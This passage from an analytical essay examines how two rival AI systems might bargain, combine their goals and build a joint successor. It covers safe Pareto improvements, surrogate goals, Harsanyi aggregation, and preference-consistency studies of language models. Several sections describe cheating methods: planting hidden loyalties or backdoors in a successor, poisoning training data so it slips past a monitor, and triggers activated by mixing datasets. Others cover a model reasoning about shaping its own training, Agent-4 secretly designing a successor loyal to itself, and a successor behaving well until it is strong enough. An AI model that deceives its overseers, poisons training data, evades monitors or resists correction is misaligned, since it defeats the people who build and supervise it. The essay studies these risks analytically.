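Nobody loses in any row. A and B have to agree on each side's odds of winning a clash, or on a simulation that would reveal those odds, but not on what is fair or how likely a clash is.

The second step keeps the demands from rising. If the delegates valued a clash at its true 50, demanding 55 would be the better choice whatever the other delegate did. High demands would be harmless between two parties that had signed the agreement, but a delegate that had learned to make them could start a real war with a party that hadn't signed.

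Oesterheld and Conitzer's argument assumes that the delegates never choose an action when another would be better whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each side's instructions must also take effect only if the other side gives matching ones. Otherwise, one country could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

Some versions don't require delegates to value outcomes differently from the parties they represent. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, a game in which two drivers race towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −9. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver 3 on average, but if each expects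 the other to swerve, each expects 5 and will refuse the coin toss.

In this example, one driver can also concede completely, which gives the other driver 8 and the one who concedes 0. Neither driver would do this on their own, but it creates more value to share. By committing to use it, together with payments and a lottery, the drivers can change every payoff *v* to 0.5*v* + 2.5. The values −9, 1, 3 and 5 then become −2, 3, 4 and 5. Every payoff is at least as high as before, and because all differences between payoffs are halved, the drivers have no reason to choose differently. If both refuse to swerve, the method reduces the chance of a real crash to 5/12 but doesn't eliminate it.

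Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe another method that works in nearly every game where the parties' interests are not completely opposed. But the parties must sell a financial contract to an outsider, and two AIs that had defeated everyone else might not find a buyer.

### Redirecting threats

Safe Pareto improvements can also make threats less harmful. Suppose B might threaten to wreck A's factories unless A gives up more of the prize. A could give its delegate a surrogate goal, which is an extra goal that A does not share, such as preventing B from burning B's own fuel. If the delegate cares as much about the fuel as about the factories, and burning the fuel is no worse for B than attacking, B can threaten to burn the fuel instead and be just as likely to get its way. If the delegate refuses and B carries out the threat, A's factories survive. A can make B prefer this threat by having the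 delegate care slightly more about the fuel than about the factories.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to build this into agents based on language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and tested whether the agents responded to both the same way. Simply telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked much less well than two other methods. One was further training, which they did with GPT-3.5, now a very old model. The other was to prompt the model three separate times, first to check whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, then to translate that threat into an ordinary one, and finally to respond to the translation. The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects on the agents' other behaviour.

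B would still have to believe that A's delegate really cared about the fuel, which brings back the problem of verifying another AI's goals. Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that each party may not know how attractive the other finds different threats, which makes it hard to design a surrogate goal that will draw the threats.

### Would each party accept such an arrangement?

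Parties can reject an arrangement that would benefit them all because they distrust how it will affect the bargaining. A might worry that if it agrees to make conflict less damaging, B will demand more. DiGiovanni and colleagues give conditions under which each party would choose such an arrangement for itself. Each party submits a program that makes its usual demand. If the demands clash and both programs allow renegotiation, each program lists the outcomes it would accept instead, and they choose one on both lists. A party can safely list outcomes that leave its rival no better off than if the rival had given way completely, because the rival gains nothing by bargaining harder to reach them.

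With such programs, each party gets at least as much as it would in its least preferred efficient outcome. In the meeting example, each owner is guaranteed at least 1 instead of 0. The guarantee is less useful to A and B because they can divide the prize in any way. A's least preferred efficient outcome therefore gives it nothing, and A can already expect 40 from a fight.

The guarantee would matter more if conflict were worse than surrender. In another of the Center on Long-Term Risk's examples, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, both make the same demands, but if talks fail, they try to seize power without using the device.

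These results assume that each party is certain its rival won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. They also assume the parties commit simultaneously, and that each can check how the other's program would have responded to different programs. Even then, parties may make higher initial demands because they expect a clash to do less harm, much as insured people sometimes take more risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats exactly how to guard against this as an open question.

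The parties may also disagree about which safe Pareto improvement to adopt, since some favour one side more than others do. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a party can accept whichever one the other proposes, as long as nobody can safely improve on it. In many disputes this would remove the danger of war. But an AI that has hastily bound itself to an unconditional demand may be unable to accept any of them. Whichever improvement the parties adopt, the division of the prize still depends on the original bargaining.

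### Is bargaining or enforcement the larger problem?

Dai and a critic disagreed about what prevents humans from cooperating, and the answer affects how much AIs would gain from perfect enforcement. Besides large companies, Dai gave the example of academia, where researchers often concentrate on publishing papers instead of on the most important problems. Dai thought this was mainly because an agreement to reward publications is easy to enforce, while an agreement to reward important work is not. Better bargaining would not make the second agreement easier to enforce.

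Besides domestic quarrels, the critic gave war as an example, and suggested that AIs would fight less if they were better at working out who would win. Dai replied with the die roll example, which shows that war can also be an enforcement problem.

Dai also thought that AIs might bargain better than people if they could inspect their own utility functions and apply a formal rule such as Nash's. Another participant doubted that AIs could inspect their utility functions, because a neural network's goals may be hard to separate from the rest of the network. Even if they could, they would still have to choose between Nash's rule and the alternatives.

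Political scientists have had a similar dispute about states. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states face both problems. They can write almost any treaty in many ways, so they must first bargain over the terms and then enforce them. He also shows that solving one problem can make the other worse. States that expect to deal with each other for a long time can enforce an agreement more easily by threatening to retaliate, but they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, because the terms will apply for longer. Fearon argues that this may explain the arms competition of the early Cold War better than theories that consider only enforcement.

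Suppose the captured resources produce 100 units a year, but A and B can't use them until they agree. A party that expects half loses about 4 units by holding out for a month. If the delay raised its share from 50 to 52, it would gain 2 units a year, which would not make up for the loss in a one-year deal but would far exceed it in a deal that lasted for centuries. Perfect enforcement would therefore give A and B a strong reason to bargain hard. If A was close to victory, it would have a further reason to delay, since its position would soon improve, and B would have to decide how long to keep talking before it attacked.

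## Combining two sets of goals into one

Suppose A and B have agreed how much each side's goals should count. If they plan to adopt shared goals or build a joint successor, they must still turn two sets of goals into one. They need a compromise utility function, which will rank outcomes for the joint agent that acts for them both. The usual proposal is a weighted average. If *U*<sub>A</sub> and *U*<sub>B</sub> are the parties' own utility functions, the joint agent maximises the expected value of

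*wU*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *w*)*U*<sub>B</sub>,

where *w* is A's bargaining weight, the share of influence that A's goals receive.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The main argument for this formula is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It has three premises:

1. Each party ranks uncertain prospects by their expected utility.
2. The joint agent does the same.
3. If every party is indifferent between two prospects, so is the joint agent.

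It follows that the joint agent's utility is a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, apart from a constant that affects no decision.

By the third premise, the joint agent's utility for an outcome can depend only on A's and B's utilities for it. Each party values an even lottery between two outcomes at the average of its own utilities for them, and by the second premise the joint agent must do the same. So averaging each party's utility across two outcomes must also average the joint agent's utility, which is possible only if the joint agent's utility is a weighted sum of the parties' utilities plus a constant.

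These premises would still allow a joint agent that opposed everything its makers wanted. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an essay about building an AI to serve all of humanity, rules this out with a stronger condition, that the joint agent must prefer one prospect to another whenever every party does.

An agent that departs from the weighted sum can break this condition even if it is built with good intentions. Suppose A and B each value every unit of the prize equally, and they build an agent that tries to make the smaller of their two shares as large as possible. The agent would rather give each of them 45 for certain than toss a coin for the whole prize of 100, because the loser would get nothing. But A and B would each get 50 on average from the toss, so both would prefer it.

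Mongin (1994) reports in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* that the economist Amartya Sen and others have objected to Harsanyi's use of the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism. A and B can ignore that dispute, because they want an agent that wastes nothing and don't need it to be morally right.

### Agreeing on a scale

Multiplying a utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant, leaves the preferences it describes unchanged. But multiplying one of two utility functions can change the preferences described by their weighted average. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips counts them in boxes of 100, while an AI that wants thumbtacks counts each one. An average that gives the paperclip AI 60% of the weight would value a paperclip at 0.006 and a thumbtack at 0.4, so the joint agent would make almost nothing but thumbtacks.

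The parties therefore have to fix their scales first, for example by each giving 0 to getting nothing and 100 to getting the whole prize. The philosopher Nebel notes that Harsanyi's premises lead to a simple sum of utilities only if one chooses a suitable utility function for each person. In ethics, that choice raises the hard question of how to compare one person's benefit with another's. A and B can treat the choice as part of the bargain, because doubling the scale of A's utility function has the same effect as doubling A's influence relative to B's.

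Each AI would still need to know what the other really wants. A might claim that any share below 70 would be terrible for it, then rewrite itself to make the claim true, so B's inspection would confirm it. Dai suggests basing the merger on each AI's original goals, which the other side might work out from records of its training, unless the AI had hidden them well.

### How a 60-40 average can give one side everything

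Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning a war, like the stronger AI in Alexander's story, and each side loses 10 by fighting over the prize of 100, whoever wins, as before. A then values a fight at 50 and B at 30, so a 60-40 split leaves each 10 better off than a fight would.

Suppose also that both utilities are linear, meaning that every extra unit is worth as much as the last. If the joint agent devotes *x* units to A's goals and the rest to B's, the 60-40 average of their utilities is

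0.6*x* + 0.4(100 − *x*) = 40 + 0.2*x*.

This rises with every unit that A receives, so the agent gives A all 100. B gets nothing and would have done better to fight. If A's bargaining weight were below 0.5, B would get everything instead. At exactly 0.5, the agent would be indifferent between all divisions, so even the slightest consideration could decide the outcome.

The problem comes from combining a weighted average with linear utilities. If each party valued *x* units at √*x*, so that each extra unit mattered less than the one before, maximizing the same 60-40 average would give A about 69 units and B about 31, which is a compromise but still not a 60-40 split.

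The average also works better when the parties want different resources. In the earlier example of two regions, northern material was better for paperclips and southern material for thumbtacks. If the bargaining weight on paperclips is between one-third and two-thirds, the agent uses each region for the product it suits and makes 100 of each. Above two-thirds, it makes 150 paperclips and no thumbtacks. A small change in the weight can therefore have no effect, or a large one if it crosses a threshold.

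Whether this matters depends on what the AIs want. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that language models deciding whether to accept contracts acted roughly like risk-averse expected-utility maximisers, which implies that extra money is worth less and less to them. Buchanan and Foster found that every model they tested was risk-averse in economic settings, though to varying degrees. But an AI whose utility was simply the number of paperclips would have linear utility, and some writers on these mergers expect linear goals to matter most on the scale of the universe, where there is a great deal to divide.

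### Three ways to get a 60-40 split

**The joint agent could multiply the two scores instead of adding them.** It would maximise *x*<sup>0.6</sup>(100 − *x*)<sup>0.4</sup>, which is largest when 0.6/*x* = 0.4/(100 − *x*), giving *x* = 60. The choice of units doesn't matter here, because counting paperclips in boxes multiplies every option's score by the same number. But the result depends on where each scale starts. If the parties counted only their gains over a fight, the agent would maximise (*x* − 50)<sup>0.6</sup>(70 − *x*)<sup>0.4</sup> and give A 62. That counts A's strength twice, once in the exponents and once in the value of fighting.

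The product has a more serious drawback, which follows from Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose large factories are more efficient, so the prize yields 125 units if the agent devotes all of it to one party's goals. A lottery that gave everything to A with probability 0.6 and to B otherwise would be worth 75 to A and 50 to B, and both would prefer it to 60 and 40. The agent would refuse the lottery because either outcome leaves one party with nothing, which makes the product zero.

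The agent could instead maximize the product of the parties' expected utilities, calculated before the draw, and would then accept the lottery. But if A won, B's expected utility would fall to zero, and the agent would want to draw again. A and B would have to bind the agent to its original plan, so they would still face the commitment problem they built it to solve.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) suggests changing the utilities only slightly, so that an average no longer leaves the agent indifferent between splits. With equal bargaining weights, A and B could add 0.1 × (0.6 ln *x* + 0.4 ln(100 − *x*)) to the average, and the agent would choose a 60-40 split. This works only while each unit produces as much for A as for B. If each unit came to produce just 1% more for A, the agent would give about 93 units to A and 7 to B.

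A and B could draw lots by building an agent that pursues only A's goals with probability 0.6 and only B's goals otherwise. With linear utilities, this is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, the same as the split. After the draw, the agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser that can concentrate production and has no reason to draw again.

Sometimes a lottery is the only possible compromise. A commenter on *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* imagines one AI that cares only whether 90% of the universe becomes paperclips, and another that cares only whether 90% becomes staples. If each had a 30% chance of winning a war, both would prefer a fair coin toss, which gives each a 50% chance. But no expected-utility maximiser can prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results, so the two AIs would have to toss the coin to settle their successor's goals before it takes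 over. The commenter finds this unsatisfying because the successor would have only one side's preferences and would not reflect the agreement between them.

The lottery is also worse than a guaranteed split for parties that dislike risk. If they valued *x* units at √*x*, A would value a guaranteed 60 units at 7.7 but the lottery at only 6, and B would value a guaranteed 40 units at 6.3 but the lottery at only 4. The loser must also be unable to back out, as in Dai's example of the die roll. The parties could ensure this by giving up their power before the draw, provided that both trusted the source of randomness.

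**The joint agent could divide the resources first**, setting aside 60 units for A's goals and 40 for B's and never moving anything between them. The parties would not have to compare their utilities, and the rule would be relatively easy to check. But it would lose the gains from specialising. If A wanted paperclips and B wanted thumbtacks, and the agent divided both regions 60-40, it would make 90 paperclips and 60 thumbtacks instead of 100 of each. The agent could recover the difference by trading between the two accounts, but it would then need terms of trade. The parties would also have to decide in advance how to divide anything they discovered later.

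| Method | What A and B get | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 60-40 average | 100 and 0 | B would rather fight |
| Product | 60 and 40 | The agent refuses some gambles that both parties want, or has to be bound to its plan |
| Lottery | 60% and 40% chances of everything | One side gets nothing, and both suffer if they dislike risk |
| Fixed division | 60 and 40 | The agent wastes resources that suit the other side better |

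### When the parties expect different things

So far, A and B have agreed about the facts. Critch studied two parties who build a machine together but disagree about what it will encounter. He proved that an efficient machine must judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs, and must over time give more weight to the goals of the party whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes.

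To see why, suppose A thinks a new kind of power plant has a 0.8 probability of working, and B thinks the probability is 0.2. Their utilities are linear, and their bargaining weights are equal. An even split of a prize worth 100 gives each of them 50. But they could agree that A gets the whole prize if the plant works and B gets it if the plant fails. A then expects 0.8 × 100 = 80. B also expects 80, because B thinks the plant has a 0.8 probability of failing. Both prefer this bet to the even split.

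The joint agent can carry out the bet by adjusting the bargaining weights. Before the event, an efficient plan maximises the average of A's and B's expected utilities. Whatever the agent does if the event happens adds 0.5 × 0.8 × *U*<sub>A</sub> + 0.5 × 0.2 × *U*<sub>B</sub> to this average, so A's goals then count four times as much as B's. If the event doesn't happen, the ratio is reversed. In general, the agent multiplies each party's bargaining weight by the probability that party gave to what the agent later observed.

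The result also holds when utilities aren't linear. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to their robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever was right, each expects 27, compared with 20 from sharing. Critch proves that any robot with fixed bargaining weights would leave at least one of them worse off than under this bet. Harsanyi's formula is the special case in which the parties have the same beliefs.

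In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell built a simple agent of this kind and tested it on a simulated frozen lake. One party wanted it to reach the first of two goals and believed its moves would always succeed. The other wanted it to reach the second goal and believed each move had a 20% chance of slipping. On a lake without slips, the agent set off towards the second goal, but turned towards the first after eight successful moves. On a slippery lake, the agent slipped on its first move. The first party had thought this impossible, so that party's influence fell to zero immediately.

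Small disagreements can have large effects if they persist. Suppose A gives each of a series of events a probability of 0.6, B gives each 0.5, and every event happens. Each event multiplies A's influence relative to B's by 1.2, so after 25 events B's share has fallen from 50% to about 1%.

Desai and colleagues warn that a party that is losing its bets may be tempted to end the cooperation. They tracked each party's expectations as the agent moved, and the losing side's fell sharply once the agent turned away or the first slip occurred. A joint successor would prevent a party from leaving if its makers had already shut down, but a party that still controlled its own forces might fight.

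It is also doubtful that A and B should bet at all. They expect a total of 160 from a prize of 100, so at least one of them is too optimistic. Critch assumes that each knows exactly what the other believes and still disagrees. In practice, A might infer from B's confidence that B has seen something A hasn't. Critch suggests that a party might then give up some influence in return for the other's information. Allies who pooled all their data would have less to bet on.

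Dai replies differently, expecting that if AIs can merge, they will use decision procedures that are "closed under" merging, meaning that two agents using such a procedure could combine into one that also uses it. Dai suspects that updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it observed anything, might already qualify. Such an agent has no reason to reconsider a bet after losing it. Dai had not studied the question closely, but Critch's proof offers some support by showing that an efficient joint agent acts like a single agent who thinks that a hidden coin toss decided both how the world works and whose goals are right. Neither Dai nor Critch dealt with uncertainty about the results of calculations that the agents have not finished.

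### Do AI systems have goals that can be combined?

All of these methods start with two utility functions, but an AI built from a neural network does not come with one. The critic who doubted that AIs could inspect their own utility functions raised this objection. Researchers have since tested whether language models' preferences are consistent enough for a utility function to describe them.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The more capable models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers one outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The value that larger models placed on a lottery was also closer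 to the average value of its outcomes, as it would be for an expected-utility maximiser. When asked open-ended questions, the largest models answered more than 60% of the time with the option they had ranked highest.

Two of the other findings are relevant to merging. More capable models had more similar preferences, which might leave AIs with less to fight over. This similarity would not help if each AI valued its own power, because they would still be rivals. Mutual rewriting would also require AIs to accept changes to their values, and more capable models were less willing to do so, although an AI might agree if the alternative was a damaging fight.

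In these tests the models only stated their preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, and again found that more capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. Which option came first also strongly influenced several models, and the researchers had to remove this effect from their estimates.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices proves little. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A consistent model should never become less likely to choose an outcome as that outcome improves. On average, the models passed this test in 59.5% of cases, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning,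 passed in 80.1%. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, but the GPT-5.4 models became much more consistent when they could reason before answering.

The test is strict, because a fall from 50% to 48% between two neighbouring versions counts as a failure. The models' choices mostly moved in the right direction. These models seem to have preferences that a utility function describes only roughly. A joint agent that maximised such a function would also act on the function's errors.

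A model's stated preferences may also have little influence on what it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. They then told models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Judges preferred the work written for a highly ranked outcome in 51.2% of cases, no better than chance. In a separate comparison that kept the outcome the same, judges preferred the work written with a prompt urging the model to work harder in 76.8% of cases.

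The most awkward result for a merger comes from *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which used models' medical decisions to infer how heavily each model weighed a missed illness against a false alarm. The models' decisions were fairly consistent, but all the models struggled to describe the trade-off they were making or to adopt a different one on request. An AI with the same limitations would struggle to tell its partner what it wanted or to act on a compromise it had agreed to. The most capable models today are newer than any in these studies and may do better.

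### Merging without explicit goals

Dai first replied to the critic that the AIs would not need to write their goals down as formulas. If they could find the part of each network that evaluates outcomes, a joint agent could maximise a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. There is some evidence that such parts exist. Mazeika and colleagues could predict a model's preferences from its internal activity, and in larger models these predictions were almost as accurate as the fitted utilities.

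But even if the parties can read a preference from a network, they may not be able to remove the part that produces it and use that part elsewhere. They would also have to look inside the part from each network to put the outputs on a common scale. And a powerful agent that searched for the highest-scoring outcomes might find strange ones that neither network had learned to judge properly and neither party would want.

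Goals might also become explicit as AIs improve themselves. Dai argues that an AI with a stable, explicit statement of its values would be harder to manipulate, less likely to drift from its goals and better able to coordinate. AIs whose goals were easy to separate out might then outcompete the rest, if they were nearly as intelligent. Others in these discussions doubt they would be that intelligent. Even if Dai is right, the change might come too late for A and B.

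Finally, the AIs could do without utility functions and negotiate a successor whose values are a compromise between their own, as people negotiate constitutions. One of Dai's critics thinks a merger depends on whether the parties' goals are easy to read, not on whether the parties maximise expected utility. Companies can merge fairly easily because they have a simple common aim, making money for their shareholders. Royal marriages could unite countries because the rulers' interests stood in for the far messier interests of their subjects. Both kinds of merger served the goals that were easy to state and could leave out other interests.

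Dai points out that AIs with simple goals could more easily make those goals explicit and negotiate a successor. Unlike a paperclip maximiser, an AI that cared about everything people value could not explain its goals in one sentence, so it might be left out of a coalition or be pressured to simplify its goals before it understood them. Dai considers this bad news for humanity.

Others are less worried, because an AI with complicated goals could ask for something simple that protected those goals, such as keeping humans alive and returning resources to them later. Few agents want their goals simplified, so they would have reason to agree not to compete by simplifying them, though they would need a way to enforce that agreement too.

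## Building a joint successor and handing over power

Once A and B have agreed how to combine their goals, they still have to build the joint successor and give it everything they own. A participant in an online discussion of such mergers suggested that the two AIs would agree on a design, build the new AI in a place that both could monitor, gradually transfer all their resources to it, and then shut down. Neither would have to prove its honesty, because they could design the process so that any deviation by one AI helped the other.

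Another participant was suspicious because, in their business experience, almost every deal involves some new kind of cheating. They thought it was a bad sign when nobody could see how the other side might cheat. Someone replied that AIs could devise a very secure process without human help. Nobody can test that claim yet, but we can ask how a party might cheat at each step and what might stop it.

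### Agreeing on a design

A defender of such plans expects AIs to agree on technology more easily than on goals. Most technology can serve many purposes, so the AIs need only avoid designs that favour one AI over another.

An AI that wanted to cheat would look for a design that only seems neutral. Suppose A knows more about chips than B and proposes a processor with a flaw that A could later exploit. B could refuse any component it didn't fully understand, but the successor might then be slower or weaker. B could also ask A for ten copies of each component, take nine apart and use the tenth. If A had sabotaged one of the ten, it would have a 90% chance of being caught and a 10% chance of the bad copy ending up in the successor. This protects B only against flaws it can recognise.

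Even honest parties can have difficulty building a joint successor, because the best design may rely on methods that one side has kept secret. Sharing those methods would improve the successor, but it would also strengthen the other side if the deal then collapsed.

### Building it where both can watch

If B inspects A's own machines, A controls the surroundings and has a strong incentive to deceive B. B may also learn things A would rather keep private. One contributor to these discussions argued that a neutral site avoids both problems, because neither side controls it or has to open up the rest of its systems.

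If A wanted to cheat at this step, it would try to plant a hidden loyalty that made the successor favour A once in power, or obey a message that only A could send. The parties can block some ways of doing this by watching the construction. They can read all the code, make the chips on shared equipment, and combine random numbers from both sides, which would defeat backdoors that depend on tampering with those numbers. The training data is harder to police, because there is so much of it and every item can look harmless.

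In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested screening by telling Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned and still pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses on its own training data. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play. The researchers made the test one-sided on purpose, and such monitors are only one of Anthropic's several defences. A would have a harder time if B kept its screening method secret, but A would be about as capable as B and could build its own monitors to practise on.

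B might therefore test A's data more directly by training a trial model on it and watching how the model behaved. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, show how this can fail. In one experiment they told a small language model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

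Training longer on the original lists didn't have this effect, and training on twenty times as many produced German answers at most 4% of the time. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this is because the name Michael and the task of continuing a list always appear together in the original lists, so training can link the German habit to the task. The clean lists include the same task without the habit, which leaves the name as the best explanation.

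The effect also occurred with misalignment. The researchers trained a model on examples of an AI gaming its tests, each with a prompt that asked for this behaviour. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, about as often as before the training. When only 20% of the examples were of this kind and the rest were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. The rate under an ordinary prompt did not change, so a routine test would have missed the increase.

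A jointly trained successor might be especially vulnerable to this effect, because its training data could be a mixture of A's data and B's. B could test A's half, find nothing wrong, and then activate a hidden loyalty by adding its own honest half. Testing the whole mixture would be better, though B would still have to guess what triggers the loyalty. B could also insist on removing anything that distinguished A's data from its own. In the German experiment, the effect disappeared when the researchers took the name out of the poisoned lists. Generating every example together would be safest. The experiments used small models and data designed for the purpose, so they don't show how strong the effect would be in a large system.

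The allies could not count on a final round of clean training to remove a hidden behaviour that one of them had planted. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), describes experiments in which researchers corrupted 0.1% of the text used in a model's first stage of training. The hidden behaviour survived later training on clean data, and larger models were more susceptible.

### Is a successor any easier to trust?

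One critic argues that joint successors don't solve the original problem, because B still has to judge whether a promise will be kept. B would be judging a program instead of A, using code and simulations as evidence instead of agreements and actions. A could also secretly build a second successor, or fail to shut down. Dai, by contrast, had argued that a new AI is much easier to check than an existing one.

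Both are partly right, because trusting an ally involves several separate questions.

| What B needs to know | If A keeps running | If A and B build a successor |
|---|---|---|
| Which program is running | B depends on hardware that A controls | B helped to build the hardware and load the program |
| What the program wants | A may have hidden its goals for a long time | Neither side may know, but the program has had no time to prepare a deception |
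| What it will want later | A may change after the victory | The successor may change too |
| What else A controls | B must search for hidden copies and hardware | B must still search for them |

Dai's argument is strongest on the question of which program is running. The critic is right about A's hidden copies, because building a successor does nothing to reveal them. Watching the construction is much more helpful for checking the successor's goals if the successor is an ordinary program than if it is a neural network.

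A new network does have the advantage of having no past to falsify. In AI Futures Project's story of competing AIs, the American government orders two existing AIs to examine each other. One of them, Agent-4, is misaligned and has already altered its own records. After a week and hundreds of tests, human experts still find the evidence ambiguous. They conclude that such a misaligned AI could probably protect its goals from further training, so developers who wanted a trustworthy AI would have to train a new model by different methods. But the lack of a past is also a drawback, because B has never seen the successor behave, whereas it has seen how A behaved through a long campaign.

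Defenders of the idea point out that people build joint agents too. Countries set up the United Nations and business partners set up companies, and these bodies then act for all their founders. The critic replied that the United Nations can't enforce much and works only when cooperation suits its members. A more basic difference from a joint successor is that the founders of these bodies keep most of what they own and can usually leave.

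### The builders' alignment problem

Even if neither ally cheats, they still have to give a new mind exactly the goals they agreed on. Training strengthens whatever produces good results on the training examples rather than installing goals directly, and many different goals may produce those results.

Training can teach a model something other than what was intended. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave in general. The researchers could train a model to learn only the narrow behaviour, but they had to add an extra term to the training objective. Without that term, training tends to produce general misalignment, which fits the examples better and is less sensitive to small disturbances. A and B could have a similar problem with good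 behaviour. They might train the successor to divide data centres evenly and find that it had learned some broader idea of equality that neither of them wanted.

The new mind might also work against its training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), from the safety lab Apollo Research, reports that in transcripts from standard tests, the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions might affect future training. In some cases it considered that a bad action could be reinforced and become more likely later. The researchers had not tried to elicit this reasoning, and the tests where it appeared didn't mention training or future models. Their best guess is that it developed out of elaborate reasoning about tests and a habit of seeking reward during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

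GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that a misaligned model could use the same reasoning to preserve bad goals, behaving well in training to avoid being changed. A half-trained successor might mislead both of its makers in this way. If the successor learned from examples of A's and B's behaviour, each maker could also adjust its own examples to pull the successor towards its own goals.

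AI systems are getting better at correcting each other's faults, at least when tests can measure them. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems devise training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced the failures significantly and largely preserved the models' general abilities. A and B would be far more capable than these systems and might progress quickly towards any goal they could measure.

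But Anthropic notes that such tests are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that the researchers didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. A joint successor would probably keep learning long after its makers shut down. Its makers would also have to test how it behaves when nobody is left to oppose it, a situation they could only simulate.

In the *AI 2027* scenario, Agent-4 puts off part of this problem. It has to design a successor, Agent-5, that will secretly serve Agent-4 instead of the company that owns them. Agent-4 starts with little more understanding of AI goals than humans have, but it has 300,000 copies doing research at 60 times human speed. It also discovers that it doesn't know exactly what it wants, because its drives conflict. So it gives Agent-5 a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4, and leaves the details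 for later.

This replaces a description of Agent-4's values with a reference to Agent-4 itself. A and B could try the same thing by telling their successor to use half of its resources as A would have wished and half as B would have wished. But Agent-5 can still consult Agent-4 when it takes over the work, whereas A and B plan to shut down. They could leave frozen copies of themselves as a record, but the successor would have to interpret the copies correctly, and anyone who restarted one would bring back a rival.

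### Transferring resources in instalments

If A handed over everything at once, B could keep its own forces and seize it all. The proposal therefore calls for a gradual transfer. Whether this is safe depends largely on what the successor can do with the first instalments.

Suppose A and B each start with 50 units of strength, and a side's chance of winning is its share of the total strength in the fight. As before, the prize is worth 100 and a fight reduces each side's payoff by 10. The successor will use half of the prize for each party's goals, so A gets 50 if the transfer succeeds. A has also hidden 5 extra units of strength. The two parties hand over equal amounts at the same time, and the table shows what A could expect from attacking at different stages.

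| Strength each side openly holds | A's value for attacking if the successor can't fight | A's value for attacking if the successor defends B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42 | 42 |
| 25 | 45 | 19 |
| 10 | 50 | 4 |
| 5 | 57 | 0 |
| 0 | 90 | −5 |

If the successor only stores what it receives, A's small reserve matters more with every instalment. Once each side openly holds fewer than 10 units, A gains more by attacking than by finishing the transfer. But if the successor defends whichever parent is attacked, each instalment makes cheating less attractive, and the reserve is nearly useless by the end.

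The same principle applies if one side has to go first. Assume now that neither side has hidden anything. If A hands over a third of its strength to a successor that can't fight, B's chance of winning rises to 0.6, and attacking is worth 50 to B, the same as cooperating. A larger first transfer would tempt B to attack. If the successor can fight, A loses nothing by going first, because the strength it gives up still protects it.

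The successor should therefore be able to fight from the start, but this means trusting it early. The parents can treat the first instalments as a trial and take their resources back if the successor misbehaves. Once they have given it half of their combined strength, however, they are no longer stronger than it is, even together. A successor with the wrong goals would have a reason to behave well until that point. If it reasoned about its situation as GLM-5.3 occasionally does about training, it might work this out without prompting.

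Control of some resources is also hard to transfer. A data centre that A gives away stays on land that A's robots may still guard, next to power stations that A may still run. A could install the successor there and keep a way to switch it off or alter it. B would then have to check A's hardware, which neutral ground had made unnecessary.

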